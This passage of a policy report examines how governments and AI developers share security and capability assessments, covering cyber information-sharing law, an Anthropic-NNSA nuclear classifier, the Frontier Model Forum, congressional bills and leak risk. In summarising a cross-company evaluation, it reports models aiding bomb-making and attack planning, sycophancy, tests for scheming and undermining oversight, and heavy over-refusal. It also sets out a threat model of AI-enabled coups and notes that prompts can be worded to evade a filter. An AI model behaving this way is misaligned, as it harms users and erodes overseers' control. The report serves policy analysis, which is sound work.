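As of early December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally passed it for ten years, to September 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September as part of a temporary funding law. When the Act lapses, its protections still cover information that companies had already shared.

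The House's annual defence bill would renew the Act until 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a letter from 35 business associations supporting this change. But Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran. Congress had also not agreed on another temporary funding law by 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

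Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is the main opponent of a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he insists it include a provision on free speech. He will lose the chair in January, but he could still slow a bill down, as any single senator can.

A lapse would now affect AI policy directly. Several industry associations told the House in July that, according to the administration, the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depends on the Act's protections.

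### Did the sharing work?

Automated Indicator Sharing has had trouble keeping its members. DHS OIG gives these figures, which count indicators and defensive measures together:

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general found in a 2024 report that the sharing of indicators had dropped by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* explains that this happened largely because one important federal agency stopped contributing. The inspector general did not name the agency, which had security concerns about moving data from its own system into the shared one.

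Participation fell because the cybersecurity agency had no strategy for recruiting and keeping members, and in May 2022 it paused its efforts to promote the system without explaining why. At least one major organisation didn't know the system existed until it did its own research. The inspector general tried to interview the agency's senior leaders about the pause but could not.

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the items in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. The total would fall sharply again if that company left.

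The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while membership was still growing. Five years later, officials at the Commerce Department still complained that many indicators had too little context to tell whether they were out of date. The Treasury's security centre said warnings from the cybersecurity agency had arrived weeks or months after the attackers were active.

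The evidence from companies is more favourable, but there is little of it. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views on the system. Ten replied, all private organisations, and said it was useful and effective. Satisfied members may have been more likely to answer, and the many that have left since 2020 presumably thought less of it. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, so it would not have to prevent many serious attacks to pay for itself, but nobody knows how many it has prevented.

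According to IC OIG, the Treasury found that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its value. When agencies declassified it, they often removed the context. A bank might then receive an address to block without knowing who was using it or whether the danger had passed.

### Briefing executives on China and Taiwan

Officials have also given executives secret briefings on a foreign government's strategy, rather than on software flaws. From 2018, Senator Mark Warner and his Republican colleagues Marco Rubio and Richard Burr arranged classified briefings on China for technology companies, investors and universities. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that senior intelligence officials warned them about cyberattacks, intellectual property theft and the risks of doing business in China.

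The senators came from both parties, so executives had less reason to suspect that the briefings served one party's campaign. It is hard to say what the briefings changed. Many American companies became warier of China in the following years, but tariffs, export controls and the pandemic also gave them reasons to leave.

The evidence is somewhat better for a briefing on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was frustrated that technology companies were reluctant to move chip production elsewhere, according to MacRumors (2026). She asked the heads of the CIA and national intelligence to brief their executives. The *New York Times*, quoted by 9to5Mac, reported that Tim Cook of Apple, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD met in a secure room in Silicon Valley that July, and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm joined by video. They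 heard that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027.

Cook told officials afterwards that he slept "with one eye open". But heise online's *CIA briefing on Taiwan* reports that Apple did not place significant orders with American chipmakers as a result, and judges that Trump's later tariffs worked better. The executives may have doubted the forecast, or they may have believed it but found moving too expensive, especially if their competitors stayed in Taiwan and kept their costs down.

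The briefing may also have told them little new. William Burns, the CIA's director, had said publicly that February that China's leader had ordered his military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The firmware changes that manufacturers made after the 2010 briefing cost much less, and each manufacturer could make its own computers safer without waiting for the others. An AI developer would probably react to a secret warning in the same way. It might add a filter within a week but be less willing to delay a profitable model for six months while its rivals released theirs.

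### Who gets an advantage

Officials who choose which companies to brief may give those companies a commercial advantage. A manufacturer that hears about a firmware flaw a year early can sell safer computers sooner. At the Taiwan briefing, Nvidia and AMD, which compete in AI chips, received the same warning. Intel was not among the reported guests, although it wanted to make chips in America for such customers. Raimondo invited the people she needed to persuade to support her policy, which was sensible for that purpose but meant the intelligence was not shared neutrally.

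The three American programmes handled the problem differently.

| Programme | Who could join | Protection for companies that took part | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contractor programme | A small group, then all cleared contractors, then many without clearances | Analysts remove details that identify the victim | Companies can share through a government centre and need not deal with each other directly |
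| Enduring Security Framework | Companies that officials invited | Private meetings | No special exemption, though officials led the discussions |
| 2015 Act | Any company, and the automated system is open to any that accepts its terms | Limits on lawsuits and public disclosure | An exemption for sharing about cyber threats |

The Enduring Security Framework was the least open of the three, and it did the most to draw rivals into joint work. It relied on the legal authority of a Homeland Security advisory council, which exempted meetings between officials and companies from the usual requirement to be open to the public. The framework became more open over time. Industry participation almost tripled after 2010, and in May 2021 the group published its first report under its own name, on threats to 5G mobile networks, so companies that had not taken part could read its advice. The Department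 of Homeland Security abolished the advisory council in March 2025.

Sharing information more widely made it less useful. The firmware briefing was specific and alarming, and a handful of companies acted on it. Automated Indicator Sharing treated all participants alike, but much of the information it sent was stale or hard to interpret. That may be partly due to poor management, which the agency could improve. But even with a well-run system, a government can't send its most sensitive intelligence to hundreds of organisations.

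### When the secret is about a rival's product

All these programmes warned companies about an outside attacker. If a foreign spy service breaks into one aircraft manufacturer, its competitors want to know how, and the victim loses little by telling them once officials have removed its name. The assessment of Model X is about a product the other companies are trying to beat, so the developer could lose customers or its technical lead if the assessment were shared.

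Removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity, because only a few companies make models that capable, and the date of the test or a description of the safeguards would probably identify the right one. The Pentagon's analysts could cut such details because the important information was the attacker's address. But a competitor that wanted to protect its own customers from Model X would need to know which model it was.

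The recipients also couldn't repair Model X. They could test their own models for the same ability, and a short warning would be enough for that, without the score, the safeguards or the training note: "An advanced model can now break into well-defended networks. Check yours." An agency that sent them more would have to explain what the extra detail let them protect.

The firmware case is the closest parallel to sharing an AI assessment, because the flaw was in the companies' own products and American officials had found out how dangerous it was. But the flaw affected several manufacturers, so each had something to fix and none could easily use it in advertising against the others. Officials could follow this example if they found a way to bypass the safeguards on every company's models, but it would be a poor guide if only one company's models had the weakness.

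Antitrust law would also be a greater problem. The 2015 Act might cover a software flaw that Model X had discovered, or a method criminals were using to break into networks with the model. It is much less likely to cover a meeting at which five developers read the assessment and agreed to postpone their next models. The Act does not protect discussions of future competition, and a court could see the agreement as rivals holding back products together, however good their reason.

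## Sharing nuclear safeguards and other safety findings among AI developers

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter that detects conversations about building nuclear weapons and offered to help its competitors set up their own. It had developed the filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after America's nuclear stockpile. The case is useful because the public can see fairly well which secrets the government shared with the company and which it kept.

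### Building the nuclear filter

In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for an advanced model. They could therefore compare the model's answers with what they knew about real weapons, which Anthropic's own staff could not have done. President Biden later made NNSA the government's lead tester of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*.

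After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team see it, much as an intelligence agency writes a tearline. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

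NNSA and Anthropic needed example conversations to check the classifier, but NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' chats, so they made up examples instead. Anthropic started from sample prompts that NNSA supplied and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

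The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it labelled the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign.

The test was small and rather artificial. Judging by the three percentages, nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would have had a fair chance of making no mistakes on 80. In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless, so at that rate false alarms could outnumber real ones. Anthropic's classifier may also have done better on these examples than it would on new ones, because Anthropic had refined it with feedback on similar prompts.

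The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic turned it on for a portion of Claude's conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who only wanted to discuss them. A second check, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that it worked well, but its announcement gave no error rates for real conversations.

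### What crossed to competitors

| Layer | Did Anthropic get it? | Could other developers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's knowledge of weapons | No sign of it | No |
| What the testers got out of Claude | Unclear | Not from the announcement |
| List of warning signs | Yes | Apparently only from NNSA |
| Method of building the classifier | Yes | Yes, Anthropic offered it |

Anthropic's announcement does not reveal the capability assessment in the second row. A competitor could build the same safeguard without learning how much information about bombs Claude could provide. Anthropic also gave up little by offering the safeguard, because a filter does not make a rival's model more capable or expose a weakness in Claude. Sharing the filter still carries some risk. Anyone who obtained the list of warning signs could word questions to avoid them, and the list is more likely to leak as more companies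 hold it.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic called the work a blueprint that other developers could follow "in partnership with NNSA", so a competitor would apparently need the agency's cooperation. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

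As of early December 2026, no other developer appeared to have announced that it had done so, although a company might use such a filter without saying so publicly. OpenAI also works with NNSA's laboratories and has put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, but OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration* describes this work as support for scientific and technical research. Companies that let people download their models have less use for the filter because, as Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* notes, filtering the output of such models is extremely difficult.

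According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), experts at its 2025 workshops warned that it was hard to make progress on weapons without access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore studied the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian sites instead. It listed classifiers as one possible safeguard but did not report that any other member had adopted the NNSA's classifier.

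The Forum also suggested that an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, rather than knowing how to use it. If so, a company that hasn't installed the filter may be taking a smaller risk than it appears to be. But secrecy was a problem even on this safer subject, because details of how nuclear sites are protected are often sensitive or classified too. Without them, developers struggle to design realistic tests or decide which results should worry them.

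### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum has a broader arrangement for sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

- **Weaknesses in models**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards.
- **Threats to models**, such as the people trying to steal or manipulate them and the methods they use.
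- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to act without human direction.

The last category would cover the main finding on Model X, that it breaks into well-defended networks. If Model X's developer belonged to the Forum, it could share this finding with the other members but would not have to.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from one another only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, tests and systems for detecting misuse. A member that planned a product around a rival's disclosure would presumably break the agreement, but the rival would find this hard to prove. According to an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists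 in part to solve exactly this problem*, the agreement's full text is not public, and the commenter could not tell how anyone would enforce it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It said the Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking questions that could be asked for good or bad purposes. The publication gave no example of a shared weakness that an outsider could check.

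Companies outside the Forum do not yet receive any of this information. xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI for government testing, is not a member. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

Governments are also outside the agreement. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described its work to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on the classified benchmark (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He said that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, and that he wanted policymakers to build on existing channels before creating new ones. The Forum itself was still exploring how it might share information with governments.

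A government's test result could therefore reach a competitor through the Forum only if the tested developer had received it, was allowed to share it and chose to do so. The June order's clause on sharing assessments "as appropriate" could bypass the developer's choice, because officials would decide what to send and to whom.

Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption is for cyber threats, but the Forum's agreement also covers biological weapons and models that act on their own. He wanted similar guidance on when information a company volunteers to an agency might become public.

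### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its in-house safety tests on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI ran its own on Anthropic's that summer. Both companies tested models already on sale, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the other's tests could run. They shared their results with each other before publishing separate reports on 27 August, to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's report, and OpenAI (2025) is OpenAI's.

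| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattering users, helping with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Putting a developer's instructions above a user's, resisting jailbreaks, making things up, scheming |
| Good results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude was very good at keeping a password secret |
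| Poor results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests for made-up answers |

Anthropic automated much of the testing, using one version of Claude to play the user in more than a thousand simulated conversations and another to score the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events, often after a simple direct request. Bowman and colleagues stressed that they had tested the models without some of the protections around them, so the same requests might have failed in ChatGPT. They found no model from either company that was "egregiously misaligned", meaning drastically at odds with what its developers intended.

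Both companies published unflattering results about their own models as well as their rival's. All the models except o3 were sycophantic, and some went along with users who seemed delusional. By August, publishing these results was less risky for OpenAI because it had just released GPT-5, which it said had improved on several of these weaknesses.

The joint tests by Anthropic and OpenAI show that direct competitors can test each other's models and publish the results without an obvious commercial disaster. But the models were already public, and most of the tests measured what a model tends to do, whereas a capability assessment measures what it can do. A finding about an unreleased model would be more valuable to a competitor. The cooperation was also fragile. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly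 afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

### What a competitor gains from an assessment

A warning about Model X would give a competing developer a reason to check its own model, since models of similar size and training often have similar abilities. The competitor would also learn that the ability can be achieved. Training is expensive and chips are limited, so a company choosing among many ideas that might not work would find one that has already succeeded elsewhere more attractive. If the assessment mentioned that Model X had improved after a particular kind of practice, the competitor would also know which kind of training to invest in. Officials could cut that detail, but even a one-line warning would reveal that the ability exists.

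How much a competitor gains from seeing a secret assessment depends on how surprising the result is. Meserole testified that the hacking skills of the latest models followed a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from roughly 60 per cent to 87 per cent within about a year. Leading models reached around 80 per cent, and Mythos scored 93. A company that had followed the trend would have learned little from a secret assessment confirming it. Learning of an unexpected jump would help a competitor far more, but officials would also have more reason to warn other companies about it.

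On 30 April 2026, the same month as its evaluation of Mythos, Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Like Mythos, a version of GPT-5.5 had solved one of the institute's complex simulated networks. OpenAI could hardly have built that skill in the few weeks after the news about Mythos, so it was probably already close. A company further behind might have gained more from the news.

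Imitators might gain the most from seeing an assessment. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one without permission. Meserole explained that this transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. An imitator would learn from the assessment which model to copy and which skill to draw out of it.

### Risks at the receiving company

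The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, but AI developers recruit from all over the world. The researcher best able to check a model for a dangerous ability may therefore be a foreign citizen who isn't allowed to read the classified reasons for checking it.

Foreign ownership creates a similar problem for a whole company. Before sharing an assessment, an agency would want to know whether a foreign investor could press managers to reveal it. Excluding every company with foreign investors would give the others an advantage unrelated to the quality of their safety work.

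Employees may also steal what their company receives. In March 2024 a federal grand jury indicted a Google engineer for theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files on AI technology while secretly working for companies based in China, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024).

A criminal complaint in October 2026 described another way secrets might be lost. According to the Justice Department, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The department said people regularly used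 the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with government, according to Free Press Journal's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*.

These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed its model files, source code or customer data.

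An unclassified warning about a competitor's model is more exposed than a classified assessment, because executives would probably discuss the warning in an ordinary conference room, where nobody should discuss the assessment.

A company could also misuse an assessment without disclosing it. AI developers compete to sell their models to federal agencies, sometimes at deep discounts, as Axios noted in 2025. A salesperson who knew that Model X's safeguards were weak could encourage an agency to ask every bidder about safeguards. The company's lobbyists could press Congress for a rule that its own model met but Model X did not. Neither would have to quote the assessment, and an outsider could not easily tell that they had seen it. The Forum's limits on use should prevent this for information that its members share, but a government that shared an assessment directly would need to set its own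 limits.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Companies share less when they expect disclosure to harm them. The Forum argues that members will lose trust in an information-sharing scheme if their disclosures can lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or commercial disadvantage. It also warns that companies will withhold information if taking part in a scheme triggers a legal duty to report to regulators. The Forum represents large developers and has an interest in this conclusion, but the Pentagon's contractor programme is based on the same idea.

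The secrecy also harms the companies. Bowman and colleagues point out that much of the research on testing models for bad behaviour takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. Each company may therefore miss a problem that another has already found. The possible tests are too varied for one team to think of them all, and OpenAI reported that Anthropic's tests had put OpenAI's models in unfamiliar situations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for severe risks, told lawmakers that companies need channels to share information with one another as well as with the government, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

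Competition can improve safety because a customer such as a bank may pay more for a model with better safeguards. Developers would have less reason to build those safeguards if they had to share every improvement with competitors immediately. This is a fair argument for letting a company keep an expensive misuse filter to itself, at least for a while. The argument is much weaker for a jailbreak that works on every company's models. The company that finds it can fix its own model and tell no one, but it benefits from the secrecy only if its competitors' models remain unsafe, and the people who get hurt may not be customers of any of these companies.

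## Proposals for sharing, and the arguments for and against

Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would give outsiders more information about dangerous AI models, and researchers have published their own proposals. Most of these proposals would give information to the government, but few would require it to share its findings.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Their developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, including the results of their tests for catastrophic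 risk, meaning roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details but would have to describe and justify the cuts.

Developers would also send confidential reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers would normally report every three months on the dangers of models they use internally. Only staff with "a specific need to know" could read these reports. From 2028, Congress would get a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security.

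A state attorney general, however, could opt in to receive the incident reports themselves. Ohio's attorney general might therefore know which company had lost control of a model, while Ohio's senators would know only that some company had.

Congress would learn much more if the government restricted a model. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days, the Secretary would have to send the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the two judiciary committees. The intelligence committees are not among the required recipients. The material should be unclassified as far as practicable but could include a classified annex.

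The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show it the assessment and everything else behind the order. The clause makes no exception for classified evidence, so a company in Anthropic's position in June could read the case against its own models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes section 8 as the only way any federal body could restrict a model because of such a risk. If so, officials could not use export controls for that purpose again.

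However, the Secretary would not have to prepare a technical assessment until after publishing test methods relevant to the danger, and could issue a temporary order without an assessment. The duty to inform Congress also applies only if the government acts. If officials tested Model X, found it dangerous and did nothing, section 8 would not require them to tell anyone, even though a committee would need that assessment to know whether officials were ignoring a danger.

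### The Energy Department and the intelligence bills

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would bar anyone from releasing an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. A company that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests and give each participating developer a formal report.

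Congress is the main intended user of the results, since the bill's stated purpose is to give it evidence for regulating AI. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that summarised and analysed the test outcomes, and would update it every year. But the bill does not say which committees should receive the plan or whether part of it may be classified, and it does not require the department to send Congress its reports on individual models. A summary of trends might be enough for writing a law, but it wouldn't show whether the testers had made a mistake about a particular model.

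Section 701 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the intelligence committees' annual bill, would have the NSA run a three-year trial of giving AI developers intelligence about foreign attempts to steal, copy, sabotage or misuse their systems. The NSA would protect its sources by using tearlines (versions of reports with sensitive details removed) and employees with security clearances.

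The trial has stricter rules than the June executive order, which lets officials share assessments "as appropriate". The NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one company a competitive advantage, or exclude a company for its political views. Companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity. In the Model X case, the NSA could warn developers about the front companies trying to buy access. But the trial does not cover test results, and it is limited to companies that already serve the military or the intelligence agencies. Officials could apply the same rules to test results without waiting for a new law.

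The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes further reports that its members would receive, such as those on new uses of AI by the agencies and the risks of exporting AI technology. The bill would also have the NSA open a test facility to outside researchers for work that includes testing models before release. Congress might then be able to compare their findings with the agency's own.

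The House version, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed in July, would forbid the agencies to hide financial information from the intelligence committees. The general duty to keep the committees informed had apparently not stopped them from doing so. CyberScoop reports that the House bill would also expand the NSA's AI Security Center, which would run the Senate's trial, and strengthen the sharing of information about threats to AI.

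U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees before first using AI for certain high-risk purposes, such as choosing targets. The notice would include a summary of the tests. The rule would cover Model X only if the Pentagon wanted to use it for one of those purposes, however dangerous it might be if others used it.

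| Bill | What Congress would receive about tests or incidents | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Combined figures on incidents | Yearly, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The order, the reasons and any technical assessment | Within 3 days |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Summary and analysis of test outcomes | Within 360 days, then yearly |
| Senate intelligence bill | Report on how well the NSA's sharing trial worked | At least 90 days before the trial ends |
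| Gillibrand's bill | Summary of tests on a high-risk military use | Normally 15 days before first use |

None of these bills would routinely send Congress the NSA's assessment of a particular commercial model.

These bills have poor prospects in the current Congress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill since it was referred to a committee in September 2025. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee this September. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, had wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models.

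Ten House members of both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to House leaders in mid-September that they could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House was then about to leave until after the midterm elections. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January. The intelligence bill has the best chance, because Congress usually passes one every year. But in recent years it has done so as part of the annual defence bill, which was in trouble in early December.

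### Reporting through a clearing point

Researchers were working on ways to report dangerous capabilities before the NSA had a classified benchmark. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Zoe Williams and colleagues propose a central office called the coordinator. Someone who found evidence of a dangerous capability in a model would report it there, voluntarily or as required by law. The coordinator would send the noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could analyse the danger and respond.

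Suppose the developer of Model X noticed its hacking ability during training and told the coordinator. The coordinator might warn the cybersecurity agency and the makers of the network software that Model X attacked most easily, giving them some weeks to prepare before the model's release. The June order's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse does something similar for software flaws. However, one manufacturer can usually fix a software flaw with a single repair, while a new hacking ability may require banks, hospitals and power companies all to improve their defences.

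The scheme chooses recipients by what they can do about a danger. On that basis, a software maker would have a better claim than a rival AI developer, which could check its own model but could not repair Model X. Legislators can't repair anything, so their claim would have to be that they oversee the officials who are supposed to respond.

Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They want developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Other developers could then manage their own risks better, and policymakers could write more precise rules. The proposal helps legislators more directly, since one of its purposes is to inform rule-making.

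Both schemes mainly cover what developers know. A government that runs its own tests also learns things that no developer could report, such as how Model X compares with its rivals on the same secret tasks. If the central office belonged to the executive, it could, like any other agency, fail to pass on an embarrassing report.

### Secret capabilities and the seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a more alarming reason for sharing. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, perhaps a head of state and a few officials or the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. Until now, anyone who tried this has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the group would need far fewer people. The group would be especially dangerous if nobody else had systems as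 good at tasks such as hacking, military planning or weapons development.

Proposals include having developers share information about what their systems can do, and having governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Outsiders who know that a capability exists can ask who is using it and press for rules before anyone abuses it. If the president's officials were the only people who knew that an AI model could break into well-defended networks, nobody in Congress would know to ask whether those officials had tried it on the opposition party's network.

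This concern applies to the American arrangements even if nobody in the government has bad intentions. Under the June order the executive can get early access to the strongest models, and it alone knows how they performed on the classified benchmark. The FRONTIER Act would also give the executive confidential reports on models that companies use internally.

Sharing information may not stop a group determined to seize power. A few congressional leaders who learned about a capability in secret could not easily rally their colleagues against its misuse, and a majority loyal to the president might not want to oppose it. Sharing also increases the number of people who know which model is worth stealing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful systems, so that no group has a monopoly. That could do more to prevent a coup than sharing a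 report, but it would give more people access to a dangerous tool.

Their argument requires the government to share only part of the assessment. To notice a dangerous monopoly, outsiders need to know what Model X can do and who has access to it, but they don't need the intercepted messages or the developer's training note.

### Can legislators check what they can't read?

The most common argument for showing legislators the assessments is that they can't check the executive without the evidence it relies on. A committee needs the assessment of a model to judge whether officials had a good reason to restrict it, or ignored a danger if they allowed its release.

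Opponents can answer that Congress has other evidence. A committee can subpoena a developer's own test results, the GAO can test models already on sale, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its findings. These sources might well show that Model X is dangerous, but not what American officials knew, when they knew it, or whether they had tested the model properly.

Past access gives a better reason for doubt. Most senators did not read the full estimate on Iraqi weapons before voting on the war. Canada's committee of parliamentarians read its secret sources and still overstated some of its findings. Legislators who receive an assessment may therefore miss its mistakes, and an administration could later defend itself by saying that they had seen it.

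The senators who investigated the Iraq weapons estimate after the invasion had staff and enough time, and they found what was wrong with it. Legislators likewise need someone who can understand a test of AI capabilities, and they need to see the result while they can still affect the decision. If a president sent them 200 pages the night before a vote, they would have access but little chance to use it.

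### How much risk does each reader add?

Every additional reader is another person who might leak. If each of *n* readers leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all keep the secret with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Readers | If each leaks with probability 0.5% | If each leaks with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8, the Gang of Eight | 4% | Under 1% |
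| 40, roughly the two intelligence committees | 18% | 4% |
| 535, every voting member of Congress | 93% | 41% |

Both probabilities are invented, and the known leaks by legislators are too few and too varied to estimate a real one. The two columns differ enough that the formula can't determine how many people should read an assessment, but it shows that a small risk of a leak per person adds up to a large overall risk when hundreds of people have access.

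The calculation also leaves out the officials who have already read the document. If 300 of them had read it, each with the same 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak would already be 78 per cent, and adding the Gang of Eight would raise it by less than one percentage point. An agency that shows an assessment to hundreds of its own people therefore can't easily object to showing it to eight legislators, unless it has reason to think that they are much less careful.

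Leaks are correlated, because an assessment that embarrasses the president gives many readers the same motive to leak at the same time. For a given average risk per person, shared motives usually make it less likely that anyone leaks but more likely that several people do. The size of the group may also matter, because a leaker is easier to identify among eight people than among 535 and so may be more cautious.

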